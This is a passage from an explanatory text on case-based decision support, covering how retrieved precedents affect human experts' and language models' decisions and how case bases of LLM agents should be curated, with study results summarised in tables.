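When the search finds close cases, the choice of which ones to show the engineer may change her decision, even though the case base stays the same. Suppose an alert reads "Requests rejected at one site" and most of the nearest past outages ended when someone undid a release. The screen could show her the best example of that response, an example of every response, or a pair of examples chosen to make one response look right.

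### Three ways to choose the cases

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, compare three policies for choosing examples. In the outage system they would work like this:

| Policy | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Justification | The advice "undo the latest change", with the most similar outage that this response fixed |
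| Neutral support | The most similar outage fixed by each of the three responses, and no advice |
| Persuasion | The most similar outage fixed by undoing a release, beside the least similar outage fixed by blocking a client |

Justification means showing a past case to support an answer the system has already chosen. If that case looks nothing like tonight's outage, the engineer has a reason to doubt the advice. But for almost any common response, a large case base contains a similar-looking outage where it was used. In the company's test, the nearest past outage needed a different response 42% of the time. On those nights, she would see one plausible case and nothing to compare it with.

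Liu and colleagues add that the example should come from the same model that made the prediction. If a language model recommends undoing the release and a separate search then finds a matching past outage, that outage played no part in the recommendation. Showing it makes the advice look better founded than it is, which they also class as persuasion.

Neutral support leaves the judgement to the engineer, but it doesn't show her how common each response is. If 18 of the 20 nearest outages needed a release rolled back and one needed a client blocked, she still sees one example of each, side by side.

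The persuasion policy makes the comparison so lopsided that anyone who judges by resemblance will choose the system's answer. The user then does about as well as the model and repeats its mistakes. When the model is wrong, the user sees the closest example of the wrong answer beside the most distant example of the right one. Liu and colleagues used this policy only to test their embeddings and advise against using it in practice.

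### Training the search on what people see as similar

All three policies rely on the user seeing the resemblance that the search found. A model trained only to classify images may group them by details that people do not notice. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one model on two goals at once, with the loss

λ × Σ [−log p(y|x)] + (1 − λ) × Σ max(0, d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1).

The first sum is the usual loss for a classifier, where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the correct label y of image x. The second is the triplet loss described earlier, with a margin of 1, where r is a reference image, a is the image a person judged more similar to r, and b is the other candidate. With λ = 0.5, the two losses have equal weight. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and the distances from r to a and b are 0.8 and 1.2, the total loss is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

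Paid online workers made the similarity judgements by looking at a reference image and picking which of two others looked more like it. For photographs of butterflies and moths, 80 workers answered 50 questions each, giving 4,000 judgements. For chest X-rays of healthy people and people with pneumonia, 100 workers answered 20 questions each, giving 2,000.

Other workers, 30 in each condition, then classified new images. For each one they saw a labelled example from both classes, without the model's prediction. These are the shares they got right:

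| How the system chose the two examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral support, classifier's embeddings | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral support, embeddings also trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasion, classifier's embeddings | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasion, embeddings also trained on human judgements | 97.8% | 90.0% |

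The classifiers were right 97.5% of the time on the insects and 97.3% on the X-rays, but the neighbours they supplied were worse than random examples for the insects and no better than random for the X-rays. One likely reason is that the moth nearest to a given butterfly in the classifier's embeddings is unusually confusing, while a random moth is usually easy to recognise as a moth.

Human judgements improve accuracy a lot, probably mostly by leading to a better choice of the example from the incorrect class. The examples of the correct class seem to improve little. When the researchers showed people two of these side by side, one from each kind of embedding, people preferred the one from the human-trained embeddings only 53% of the time for insects and 52% for X-rays, and the second figure could be due to chance.

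Simulations with drawings of two imaginary insect species suggest when the method fails. The drawings varied in four features, two of which determined the species. When the simulated person judged similarity only by the two irrelevant features, neutral support gave 75.9% accuracy with the combined training and 75.3% with the classifier's embeddings. The combined training did better when the person gave some weight to the relevant features. Training on human judgements alone did worse than the classifier in most settings. An organisation therefore needs similarity judgements from people who notice the relevant features.

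The online workers had no medical training and little to go on except the two example X-rays, so their accuracy mostly measures how clearly those images conveyed the answer. A radiologist already knows what pneumonia looks like, so she may need no example or may reject a misleading one. She may also judge similarity differently from a layperson. The embeddings were tuned to judgements from the same pool of workers who took the test, so the experiment doesn't show that these embeddings would help an expert.

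On both tasks, participants would also have done about as well or better by copying the classifier. Neutral support is worth the loss in accuracy only when the person has information the model lacks, for example when an engineer has just heard about a failed network link.

### Image search in the hands of clinicians

The largest study with professionals found no benefit from similar images. For *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for photographs of skin lesions, first alone and then with one kind of help. Accuracy did not improve when they saw the four most similar past images for every diagnosis, or 28 thumbnails per case. It rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they instead saw a neural network's probability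 for each diagnosis.

Participants also took longer with the thumbnails, 16.5 seconds per case against 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of them as the test went on. Both displays came from the same network, but the thumbnails did not indicate which diagnosis the network ranked highest. The network had also been trained only to classify, and that kind of training produced poor neighbours for the online workers. The experiment does not show whether the embeddings, the crowded layout or the lack of a recommendation was to blame.

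Three studies of interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs and are hard to tell apart on CT scans, had more encouraging results. They are *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system on the interpretation of chest CTs* (Röhrich, Heidinger and colleagues, 2022), and *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025).

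| Study | Readers and scans | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe and colleagues | 8 readers, 80 scans | 46.1% | 60.9% |
| Röhrich and colleagues | 8 radiologists, 108 scans | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| Böttcher and colleagues | 2 residents, 14 scans | 35.7% | 46.4% |

Only the gain in the first row is statistically significant. Choe and colleagues showed each reader the three most similar scans and their diagnoses, without filtering by diagnosis. Agreement between readers also rose, from 0.32 to 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Part of that increase is expected because all eight readers saw the same three scans for each case. The test was also easier than diagnosis in a clinic because the database held only four diseases and every patient had one of them.

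Röhrich and colleagues' study was closer to ordinary practice, with 22 possible diagnoses. Their abstract reports a rise in accuracy from 34.7% to 42.2%, but only for readings in which the radiologist looked something up. In the other readings, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.3%. Accuracy rose by more than five points in each group but by less than two overall.

The explanation resembles the one for the kidney-stone data. Radiologists look things up when a scan puzzles them. Once the search tool made this quick, they did so in 72% of readings instead of 43%, so many scans moved from the group read without looking anything up to the group read with it. Those scans were probably easier than the ones that had always led radiologists to look something up and harder than the rest, so moving them raised average accuracy in both groups even if nobody diagnosed any better. The study was designed to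 detect a gain of 12 points and could easily have missed a small real one.

The abstract of the 2025 study also overstates its result. It reports 35.7% accuracy without the search and 53.6% with it, but the second figure comes from a different set of patients. On the same 14 patients, the two residents together got 10 of 28 answers right without the search and 13 with it. One resident improved from 5 to 8 and the other stayed at 5. A separate expert rated the search relevant in 27 of 28 cases, but the residents did so in 11 of 28 when they had to use it. The researchers suggest that beginners may find the retrieved cases harder to interpret.

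The software in that study also left normal scans out of its search, so it could suggest only diseases for the four of 28 patients who had healthy lungs. Likewise, if a company stores only real outages, its system can never suggest that an alert is a false alarm.

The clearest benefit was speed. Röhrich and colleagues estimated that reading time fell by 31%. Böttcher and colleagues found that when residents had to use the search, they spent less time on the scan and more on research, with no significant change in the total. But in all three studies, the readings with the search came after the readings without it. In Röhrich and colleagues' study, the gap was about a year, during which the typical resident reported more than 200 further chest scans, so some of the gain in speed could come from practice.

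### Letting the expert steer the search

Pathologists examining tissue for cancer often consider different features important than the ones a search system uses to match images. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) presents SMILY, a search system that lets pathologists correct the search in three ways. They can crop the image to the part that matters, mark useful results to get more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer.

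The slider works by moving the query. Two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each concept, and a simple classifier found the direction in the embedding that best separated images with the concept from images without it. If q is the query's embedding and V is that direction, setting the slider to +0.5 makes the new query

q′ = q + 0.5 × V,

and the system returns the nearest neighbours of q′. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. An outage system could offer a slider for "overload" or "recent change" at little cost.

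Twelve pathologists each diagnosed three difficult prostate images with SMILY and three with an ordinary ranked grid of similar images. On seven-point scales, they rated SMILY's examples more useful (4.7 vs. 3.7) and said they would be more likely to use it in their practice (5.6 vs. 2.7). Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two tools, but with six images per person, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

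The controls also helped pathologists check the search. When an unexpected diagnosis kept appearing, some wondered whether they had missed something, removed the feature they suspected of misleading the system, and searched again. But the controls can also mislead. A pathologist might push the results towards the grade she already suspects, then take the growing number of matches as confirmation, even though her own adjustment caused the increase. Cai and colleagues note this risk and suggest pointing out searches that the user has not yet tried. One participant worried about putting too much of his own interpretation into the query.

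Higher trust without higher accuracy is a doubtful gain, because people may follow a trusted system when it is wrong.

### Whether examples lead people to follow wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied both in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 26 volunteers guessed either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. Each volunteer judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with an AI prediction, which was wrong in six of them. For half of the cases, the volunteer also saw which details had influenced the AI, and for the other half, the two most similar past cases with the right answer and the AI's prediction for each.

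Volunteers were right about 71% of the time on both tasks with the similar cases, compared with about 60% alone and 62.5% for the AI. With the list of influential details, they did no better than alone on income and only slightly better on biographies. The two kinds of help differed mainly on cases where the AI was wrong. Right answers on those cases fell from 31 of 78 to 16 with the influential details, but only from 38 to 34 with the similar cases.

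Those 78 decisions divide sharply by how the AI had done on the two similar cases. These figures follow from the counts that Chen and colleagues published:

| AI's predictions for the two similar cases | Right when deciding alone | Right with the AI and the similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 15 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 10 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 13 of 33 | 9 of 33 |

Seeing the AI fail on two similar cases gave people good reason to overrule it. This warning was unusually reliable here, because whenever the AI was wrong on both similar cases, it was also wrong on the new one. When it had failed on one or neither, people were less accurate than they had been alone. The examples helped by showing the AI's errors, which a display of only the past case and its answer would leave out.

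The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Most participants knew machine learning well, and they had to think aloud, which probably made them more careful than an engineer working in the middle of the night. The study also had no group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so some of the gain over working alone may come from the prediction itself. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which uses a very similar design to test whether AI models can stand in for human participants, acknowledges the same limitation.

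Other experiments found examples less helpful. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples helped people less than lists of influential details in deciding when to rely on the AI. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on stock trading, in which people followed a wrong but confident AI more often when it gave examples than when it gave rules or influential details. An example that agrees with confident advice may seem conclusive. In Cau and Spano's own study, 288 people judged loan applications, and high stated confidence again made people follow the AI more.

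Adding a written argument can lead to worse decisions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on decisions about teaching. Wrong suggestions misled both groups, and written reasoning made people follow them more often, while highlighting the relevant passages had no detectable effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people labelled items with different amounts of help from a model. When the model was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together lowered their accuracy by an amount that would turn 70% into about 52%. Showing the evidence without a verdict lowered it less, and that drop could have been due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did not change accuracy, although a neutral explanation made people follow the AI more than the prediction alone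 did.

These three experiments tested arguments and evidence, not past cases, but they are relevant to systems in which a language model explains why a precedent applies. The explanation will probably read just as well when the precedent does not apply.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. It classified seven effects as positive, five as negative and six as showing no clear change. Twenty of the studies used novices, so there is little evidence on how experienced engineers or judges respond to a misleading precedent. A company should therefore test the display on its own staff, with some wrong precedents included.

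### Building the display

The best-supported way to keep an expert's mind open is to show the nearest case for each of several responses. The pathologists in the SMILY project asked for this before seeing any results, and one described it as a safety net that answers "what else could this look like?" Related evidence comes from Cau and Spano's loan study, where people decided more accurately when the system described how an application would have to change for the decision to be reversed, although they found this harder to understand. A past outage that nearly matches the current one but needed a different response can likewise show which differences would change the decision.

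The failure of the 28 thumbnails suggests showing only two or three responses, with one case for each. A response should appear only if its nearest case passes the system's similarity cut-off. Otherwise the engineer has to consider a dissimilar case just because the layout has space for it.

She also needs help with the comparison. This invented display uses the March and June outages:

| | Undo the latest change | Block the traffic source |
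|---|---|---|
| Nearest outage | March | June |
| Same as tonight | Alert; one site affected | Alert; one site affected |
| Different tonight | Release is three hours old; in March it was ten minutes old | Largest client is at twice its usual load; in June it was at forty times |
| Among the 20 nearest outages | Tried in 12, worked in 9 | Tried in 5, worked in 4 |
| Would the search have advised this for the nearest outage? | Yes | No, it would have advised undoing a release |

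A reader can see from the third row within seconds that neither precedent fits well. Volunteers in the study by Chen and colleagues made such comparisons unprompted, for instance noticing that someone worked longer hours than a similar person in the examples. Some also learned from an example which details to look for. None of the experiments described here tested a list of differences, so the support for using one comes from how people reason, not from measured decisions.

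The system can compute the differences between the current case and a precedent directly from the stored fields, which is safer than asking a language model to argue that they do not matter. Differences in conditions that the response requires, such as spare capacity, should come first. Colouring the words that influenced the model is not the same as showing these differences, and several volunteers complained that it made them skim.

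Some evidence supports asking the engineer for her own diagnosis first. Tschandl and colleagues had every participant commit to a diagnosis before seeing any help. Confident participants then changed their answers 14.7% of the time, and the others 37.5%. Confident experts were usually right and gained nothing from the advice, but the least experienced participants often accepted advice that contradicted them even when they were confident. When the researchers deliberately gave 155 participants wrong probabilities, accuracy fell at every level of experience, even though everyone had answered first. The researchers did not run this test with similar images.

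Deciding first therefore reduces the influence of bad advice but doesn't eliminate it. It also takes effort. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zana Buçinca and others in which interfaces that forced people to think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. The company could ask the engineer for a one-line diagnosis only before responses that are hard to reverse, such as cutting off a customer, and show the precedents immediately when the likely remedy takes two minutes to undo.

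The main weakness of neutral support is that it gives every response the same space, and the row of counts corrects this. The row should report attempts and successes separately, and it is only as reliable as the company's record of failed responses.

The last row shows how the system did on similar cases, because showing people where it had gone wrong on such cases worked best in the study by Chen and colleagues. The company already has the data, because its leave-one-out test recorded whether the search would have found the right response for each stored outage. If the search would have failed on both of the outages most like tonight's, the engineer has a strong reason to run her own checks first. If it would have succeeded on both, she should still be careful, because when the AI in the study was right on the similar cases but wrong on the current one, volunteers gave the right answer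 only 9 times out of 33.

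## Giving precedents to a language model, and storing what it decides

Some organisations show the precedents to a language model and let it make the decision. This suits refund desks, warranty services and claims teams, which have a written policy, a steady stream of requests and a long record of past decisions. The model receives the policy, the new request and a few similar cases in a single input, and returns a decision with a reason. It may weigh those cases differently than an engineer or a doctor would, and it can decide so many requests that its decisions soon make up most of the case base.

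### Placing past cases beside the rules

The ride-hailing company DiDi has to decide who is at fault when a driver or passenger cancels a trip abnormally. Wu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Visual-Logic-Aligned Framework for Ride-Hailing Adjudication*, describe a model that does this from the details of the order, such as how long the driver stood still, and from a map of the planned and actual routes. DiDi has far too many rules and past verdicts to put into one input, so the system selects from both:

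1. A small classifier for each rule predicts whether that rule applies to the order, and the system keeps only the rules that do. The developers chose classifiers that rarely miss a rule, because leaving out an applicable rule does more harm than including an irrelevant one.
2. The system embeds the text of the order and finds the four nearest earlier orders. It searches only orders that DiDi had handled before the current one, so later verdicts can't leak into a test.
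3. A second language model reads those four orders with their verdicts and condenses what they have in common into a short note.
4. The deciding model receives the selected rules, the note and the order.

On 1,007 orders in which the driver had appealed against DiDi's first verdict, the system gave the correct verdict 91.9% of the time, compared with 70.6% without the selected rules and the note. The researchers removed both together, so the comparison doesn't show how much the past cases contributed. The note can also leave out relevant differences between cases. If three of the four earlier drivers took a detour and the current one did not, the deciding model may not be given that information, because it receives only a summary of the earlier cases.

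### Where precedents do better than rules

The best argument for giving a model past cases is that written rules often fail to capture what a group wants. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this on two tasks. The first was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, where the right answer was the moderators' actual decision. The second was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, where the right answer was the average rating from either people who had only seen toxic posts or people who had also been targeted by them.

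For each new comment, the system retrieved the 15 nearest past comments by embedding. It then showed the language model GPT-4 Turbo one past comment at a time, with the decision on it, and asked whether that comment was relevant to the new one. The system, rather than the model, made the final decision by taking the most common decision among the comments the model marked as relevant, settling ties in favour of the nearest one. For comparison, the same model also made decisions directly, using either the community's written guidelines or a list of signs of toxic content.

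| Group | Gain in accuracy from precedents over rules, model | Gain, people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, people who had seen toxic posts | 23.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Toxicity, people who had also been targets | 20.8 points | 19.1 points |
| Reddit, Coronavirus | 23.9 points | 23.3 points |
| Reddit, Games | 32.9 points | 16.0 points |
| Reddit, AmItheAsshole | 10.6 points (could be chance) | 3.3 points (could be chance) |

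The last column comes from an experiment in which members of the same groups made the selections instead of the model. In the AmItheAsshole community, people judge one another's personal conflicts and the moderators are lenient. Chen and Zhang suspect that this leniency left less room for precedents to help, but they did not test this.

The counting rule mattered as much as the cases. After marking the relevant cases, the human participants also gave their own final answer, which did not have to follow the cases they had chosen. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free answers were no better than answers based on the rules. In AmItheAsshole, the free answers beat the rules by 20 points. Chen and Zhang could not run this comparison with the model because 15 cases did not fit into its input. Current models accept much longer inputs, and most systems now give them all the precedents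 at once, which this study did not test.

The study was also small. For example, the people from the Coronavirus community judged only ten different comments. It measured agreement with the same kind of decision that the case base contained, which is the right test when a community's own judgement is the standard. A claims team applying a written policy needs a different test, because its past decisions may have broken the policy.

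### What in a precedent moves the model

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured separately how a past case's facts and its recorded decision affect a model that also has the written rules. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy, Apple's warranty and the US tax authority's rules on waiving penalties, into five or six numbered criteria each. They wrote 310 requests and kept the 65 close calls, which the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in one to three of four attempts without precedents.

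For each request, the researchers wrote six near-copies with a few details changed. Based on their facts, three of these should be approved under the rules and three denied. The researchers showed the model three near-copies at a time and changed one part at a time. The recorded decisions could be all approvals, all denials or missing.

One of the requests came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The policy covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but excludes minor inconveniences. Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the refund in three of six attempts. It was then given three precedents that deserved denial, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. It approved the refund in none of six attempts when these precedents were labeled "deny", and in all six when the same precedents were labeled "approve".

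Over all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved these shares:

| Recorded decision on the three precedents | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised approvals by 33.6 points in the middle column and 44.6 points in the last, an average of 39.1. The effect was positive under all nine policies. It was about as large whether the precedents were presented as a message from the user, an earlier message from the model or the result of a database search. In a test with invented policies, the effect fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points when DeepSeek could reason before answering.

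The facts had the opposite effect. With no decisions shown, precedents whose facts called for approval led to fewer approvals (34.6%) than precedents whose facts called for denial (58.5%). The model treated ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience when the precedent was a family with no hot water at all in winter, but as a real defect when the precedent was a crooked shower head.

As a result, it made little difference to the model's decisions whether accurate precedents were approvals or denials. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of the time when given three correctly approved cases and 32.1% when given three correctly denied ones, compared with 51.5% without precedents. The effects of the recorded decisions and the facts nearly cancelled each other out, and both kinds of precedent made the model less likely to approve.

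Telling the model to distrust or disregard past decisions only partly reduced their effect. In a separate run, the effect of the recorded decisions was 39.0 points. It fell to 21.8 when the instructions warned that past decisions might be wrong and that the decision should follow the written criteria, and to 29.1 when the instructions told the model not to rely on past decisions at all.

### Seven models compared

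Yao and colleagues repeated the test on a small, a medium and a large model from each of Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT). They also used a second set of near-copies, because the original ones often differed from the request on an unrelated criterion, such as whether the host had cancelled the stay. The new set changed only the details that made the request a close call. In each cell of this table, the first figure is for the original near-copies and the second for the new ones. An asterisk marks a figure that could be due to chance.

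| Model | Change in approvals when recorded decisions switch from deny to approve | Change in approvals when facts switch from denial to approval, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1, +51.9 | −23.8, −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2, +31.3 | −22.1, −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0, +23.1 | −27.2, −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4*, −3.6* | −19.0, −40.5 |
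| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3, +36.4 | −19.5, −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8*, +2.3* | −12.8, −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1*, −7.9 | −27.2, −41.0 |

Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions. The decisions can also affect a model whose average shift is near zero, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel. With the new near-copies, recorded approvals raised Claude Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20.

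The facts of the precedents influenced all six Claude and GPT models, but in the opposite direction. The larger models may sensibly be looking for differences, as a lawyer reading a successful claim looks for what her own client's claim lacks, though they may give weight to differences that don't matter under the rules. Or a model may simply compare the request with the precedents and raise its standard after seeing stronger cases. DeepSeek's results don't settle which explanation is right. Its answers shifted about 25 points towards denial whether people thought the request deserved approval or denial, so the shift moved it away from people's judgment on requests they would approve and towards it on requests they would deny.

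To test whether precedents improved decisions, the study compared DeepSeek's answers on 40 of the requests with answers agreed on by three people. These people judged from the policy alone and did not know the purpose of each item. DeepSeek's agreement with them rose by 20.5 points when the three recorded decisions matched their answer and fell by 18.6 points when the decisions contradicted it.

### When the search picks the cases

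In a real system, a search chooses the precedents. Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies into a case base and used keyword search to find three for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were near-copies of that request. When they reversed every recorded decision in the case base, DeepSeek's approvals moved 24.9 points towards the wrong decisions. When they removed each request's own near-copies, leaving the search to find less similar cases, the shift was still 15.6 points. They detected no such shift for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol.

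Retrieved cases with correct recorded decisions, however, made those two models worse. Compared with no precedents, agreement with the human answers fell by 19.7 percentage points for Claude Opus and 15.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol already matched the human answer 94.9% of the time without precedents in the main experiment. Reversing the recorded decisions, which made them wrong, brought Claude Opus 12 points closer to the human answers.

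An organisation could check its records carefully, confirm that wrong ones do not mislead its model, and still, without noticing, get worse decisions than it would from the policy alone. Part of the reason is probably the influence of the precedents' facts, which also lowered Sol's agreement with people whenever the precedents had no decisions.

The policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests, so a model that disagreed with the three people on those was not necessarily wrong. The researchers wrote the requests, the near-copies and the correct decisions with the help of an AI assistant. They also picked requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, which may not have been close for the other models. Decisions on clear-cut requests would probably change much less. Each of the six Claude and GPT models was tested only three times in each condition, and with only nine tested, it is uncertain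 whether some of the effects would hold for other policies.

The near-copies also resembled the requests more closely than most real precedents would. When DeepSeek instead saw near-copies of a randomly chosen different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions dropped from 39.6 points to 6.3, which could be chance. The effect of the facts fell less, from −30.3 to −16.7. Nobody has run the test on a company's own records. A claims team that handles thousands of nearly identical requests could see effects like those in the study, while a team whose requests vary more would probably see smaller ones.

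### Auditing one's own system

Because the effects differ so much between models, an organisation has to measure them on its own model, policy and records. Yao and colleagues set out their method as a procedure that others can follow:

1. Run the model several times on real or realistic requests, without precedents, and keep those it approves between 25% and 75% of the time.
2. For each request, write a few near-copies whose facts call for approval under the rules and a few whose facts call for denial.
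3. Have the model decide each request beside each set of near-copies, with the recorded decisions all set to approve, all set to deny and left out. The difference between approve and deny gives the effect of the recorded decisions. The difference between the two sets without decisions gives the effect of the facts.
4. Connect the search, let it choose the cases, and reverse the stored decisions to see how far wrong records carry over into new decisions.

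Four attempts per request are too few for the first step. When the study made 34 more attempts per request, only 24 of its 65 close calls stayed between 25% and 75%. The audit took only 2,730 short decisions for each Claude and GPT model. The organisation should repeat it whenever it changes the model, since models from the same company differed widely.

The organisation should also have a few people decide 40 or 50 of the requests from the policy alone, then compare how often the model agrees with them with and without precedents. If precedents lower the agreement, it can leave them out where the policy is clear and retrieve them only where the policy is vague and past practice is the best guide to what it means. This would fit the results of Chen and Zhang, who studied communities with standards that their written guidelines did not capture. The organisation could also copy their design,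 in which the model judges only whether each case is relevant and a simple count determines the decision. Their model saw the recorded decision while judging relevance, so a more careful version would hide it. Nobody has tested whether counting avoids the effects that Yao and colleagues found.

### When the model's decisions become new cases

Once a model handles a large share of the requests, the retain step of case-based reasoning stores its decisions as cases, and later searches retrieve them. Take an invented claims model that is right 70% of the time on its own. For half of its requests it finds a close past case and copies the response, and one copy in ten goes wrong. If every stored case is right, its accuracy is

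0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80%.

Now suppose the company stores every decision, and searches soon return mostly the model's own decisions. Only 80% of the stored cases are then right, so accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 71%. The next generation of cases is 71% right, which lowers accuracy to 67%. Accuracy eventually settles at about 64%, which is worse than the model would do without a case base.

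Checking decisions before storing them can improve accuracy, but the gain depends on how many wrong decisions the check rejects. If it rejects 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, accuracy settles at about 77%. If it rejects only 20% of the wrong decisions, accuracy settles at about 66%, hardly better than with no check.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital patients' records, one planned a car's route for the next few seconds, and one identified types of attack from network traffic. Each system retrieved its most similar past tasks and used them as examples. In all three, the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the output resembled the old output, which the researchers call *experience-following*. This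 is how a case base helps, but it also means that a wrong output leads to more wrong outputs on similar tasks, which the system may store in turn. They call this *error propagation*.

They compared four rules for adding cases, starting each system with 100 to 180 cases:

| What the system stored | Patient records, right answers | Driving, successful routes | Network attacks, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
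| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose output matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

For the first two systems, storing every output worked worse than storing nothing new, even though it gave the patient-record system 2,411 cases instead of 100. Storing only outputs that matched the right answer more than doubled that system's accuracy, with fewer than half as many cases as storing everything. This rule simulates a human reviewer who never makes a mistake, so it gives an upper estimate of what review could achieve.

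To confirm that errors were spreading, the researchers reran the driving system with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored route with the correct one. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the system stored everything or relied on the language model's judgement of what to store. Adding errors to the 180 cases the system started with also did lasting damage. Performance fell sharply within 500 tasks, even though the system stored nothing new.

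### Rules for deleting cases

Cases also have to be removed from a case base. Editing rules such as Dennis Wilson's, which suit records written by people, decide whether to remove a case by comparing it with its neighbours. A system that logs which cases it used can also judge them by their results, and Xiong and colleagues tested two rules that do this.

The first deletes rarely used cases, meaning those the system has retrieved no more than α times within a set period. For patient records, the researchers deleted any case that the system had not retrieved in a period of 200 tasks.

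The other rule deletes cases that led to poor results. Once the system has used a case about five times, it averages the quality of the outputs it produced with that case's help, and deletes the case if the average is at or below a threshold β. For patient records with a perfect check, β was 0.7, so the system kept a case only if it led to the right answer more than 70% of the time.

The quality scores came from the same check that decided which cases to add. Its reliability determined whether deletion helped:

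| Deletion rule | Patient records, perfect check | Patient records, language model as check | Network attacks, perfect check | Network attacks, language model as check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 31.4% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Rarely used | 39.0% | 30.3% | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| Poor results | 42.7% | 32.0% | 67.7% | 53.1% |
| Both rules | 42.9% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 53.8% |

With a perfect check, deleting cases with poor results raised accuracy by about four points on both tasks. When the language model did the checking, the same deletion rule lowered the network system's accuracy by 7.6 points, because the model misjudged outputs and the rule deleted useful cases.

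Deleting rarely used cases barely changed accuracy and saved a lot of space. The patient-record system with the perfect check kept 302 cases instead of 1,012, and 248 when it used both rules. (The paper's formula for the combined rule deletes a case only if both rules agree, but that would leave more cases than either rule alone. The system evidently deleted a case if either rule applied.)

The rule about poor results worked by deleting cases that were about as similar to new tasks as the cases it kept, but whose own outputs were much less similar to the outputs they led to. Xiong and colleagues call this *misaligned experience replay*, and it resembles the problem of near neighbours that need different responses. A system can therefore use its usage logs to find some such cases without anyone comparing pairs of records.

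Both rules carry risks in the company's outage system. The four outages caused by an overloading client might go unused for months, and a rule based on recent use could delete them just before the next one. Deleting cases with poor results would repeat the mistake from the kidney-stone data, because a case retrieved only for difficult outages will have a low average even if it is the best guide. The company can reduce both risks by moving cases to a searchable archive instead of deleting them, and by comparing each case's results with those of other cases used on equally hard outages.

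### What a wrong deletion costs

Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured what happens when the labels that guide deletion are wrong. The 530 test questions were about facts that change, such as where someone lives after a move, and each came with about ten stored statements, some outdated. With perfect labels, deleting the outdated statements raised the accuracy of three language models by 19 to 23 percentage points on a subset of 204 questions. The gain shrank as Vinayaka corrupted more of the labels, and when about half were wrong, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

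Deleting a statement the model needed did more harm than keeping an outdated one. When 40% of labels were corrupted so that outdated statements were kept, deletion still gained 10.7 points over no deletion. When the corruption instead caused current statements to be deleted, the result was a loss of 3.3 points, although that loss could be chance.

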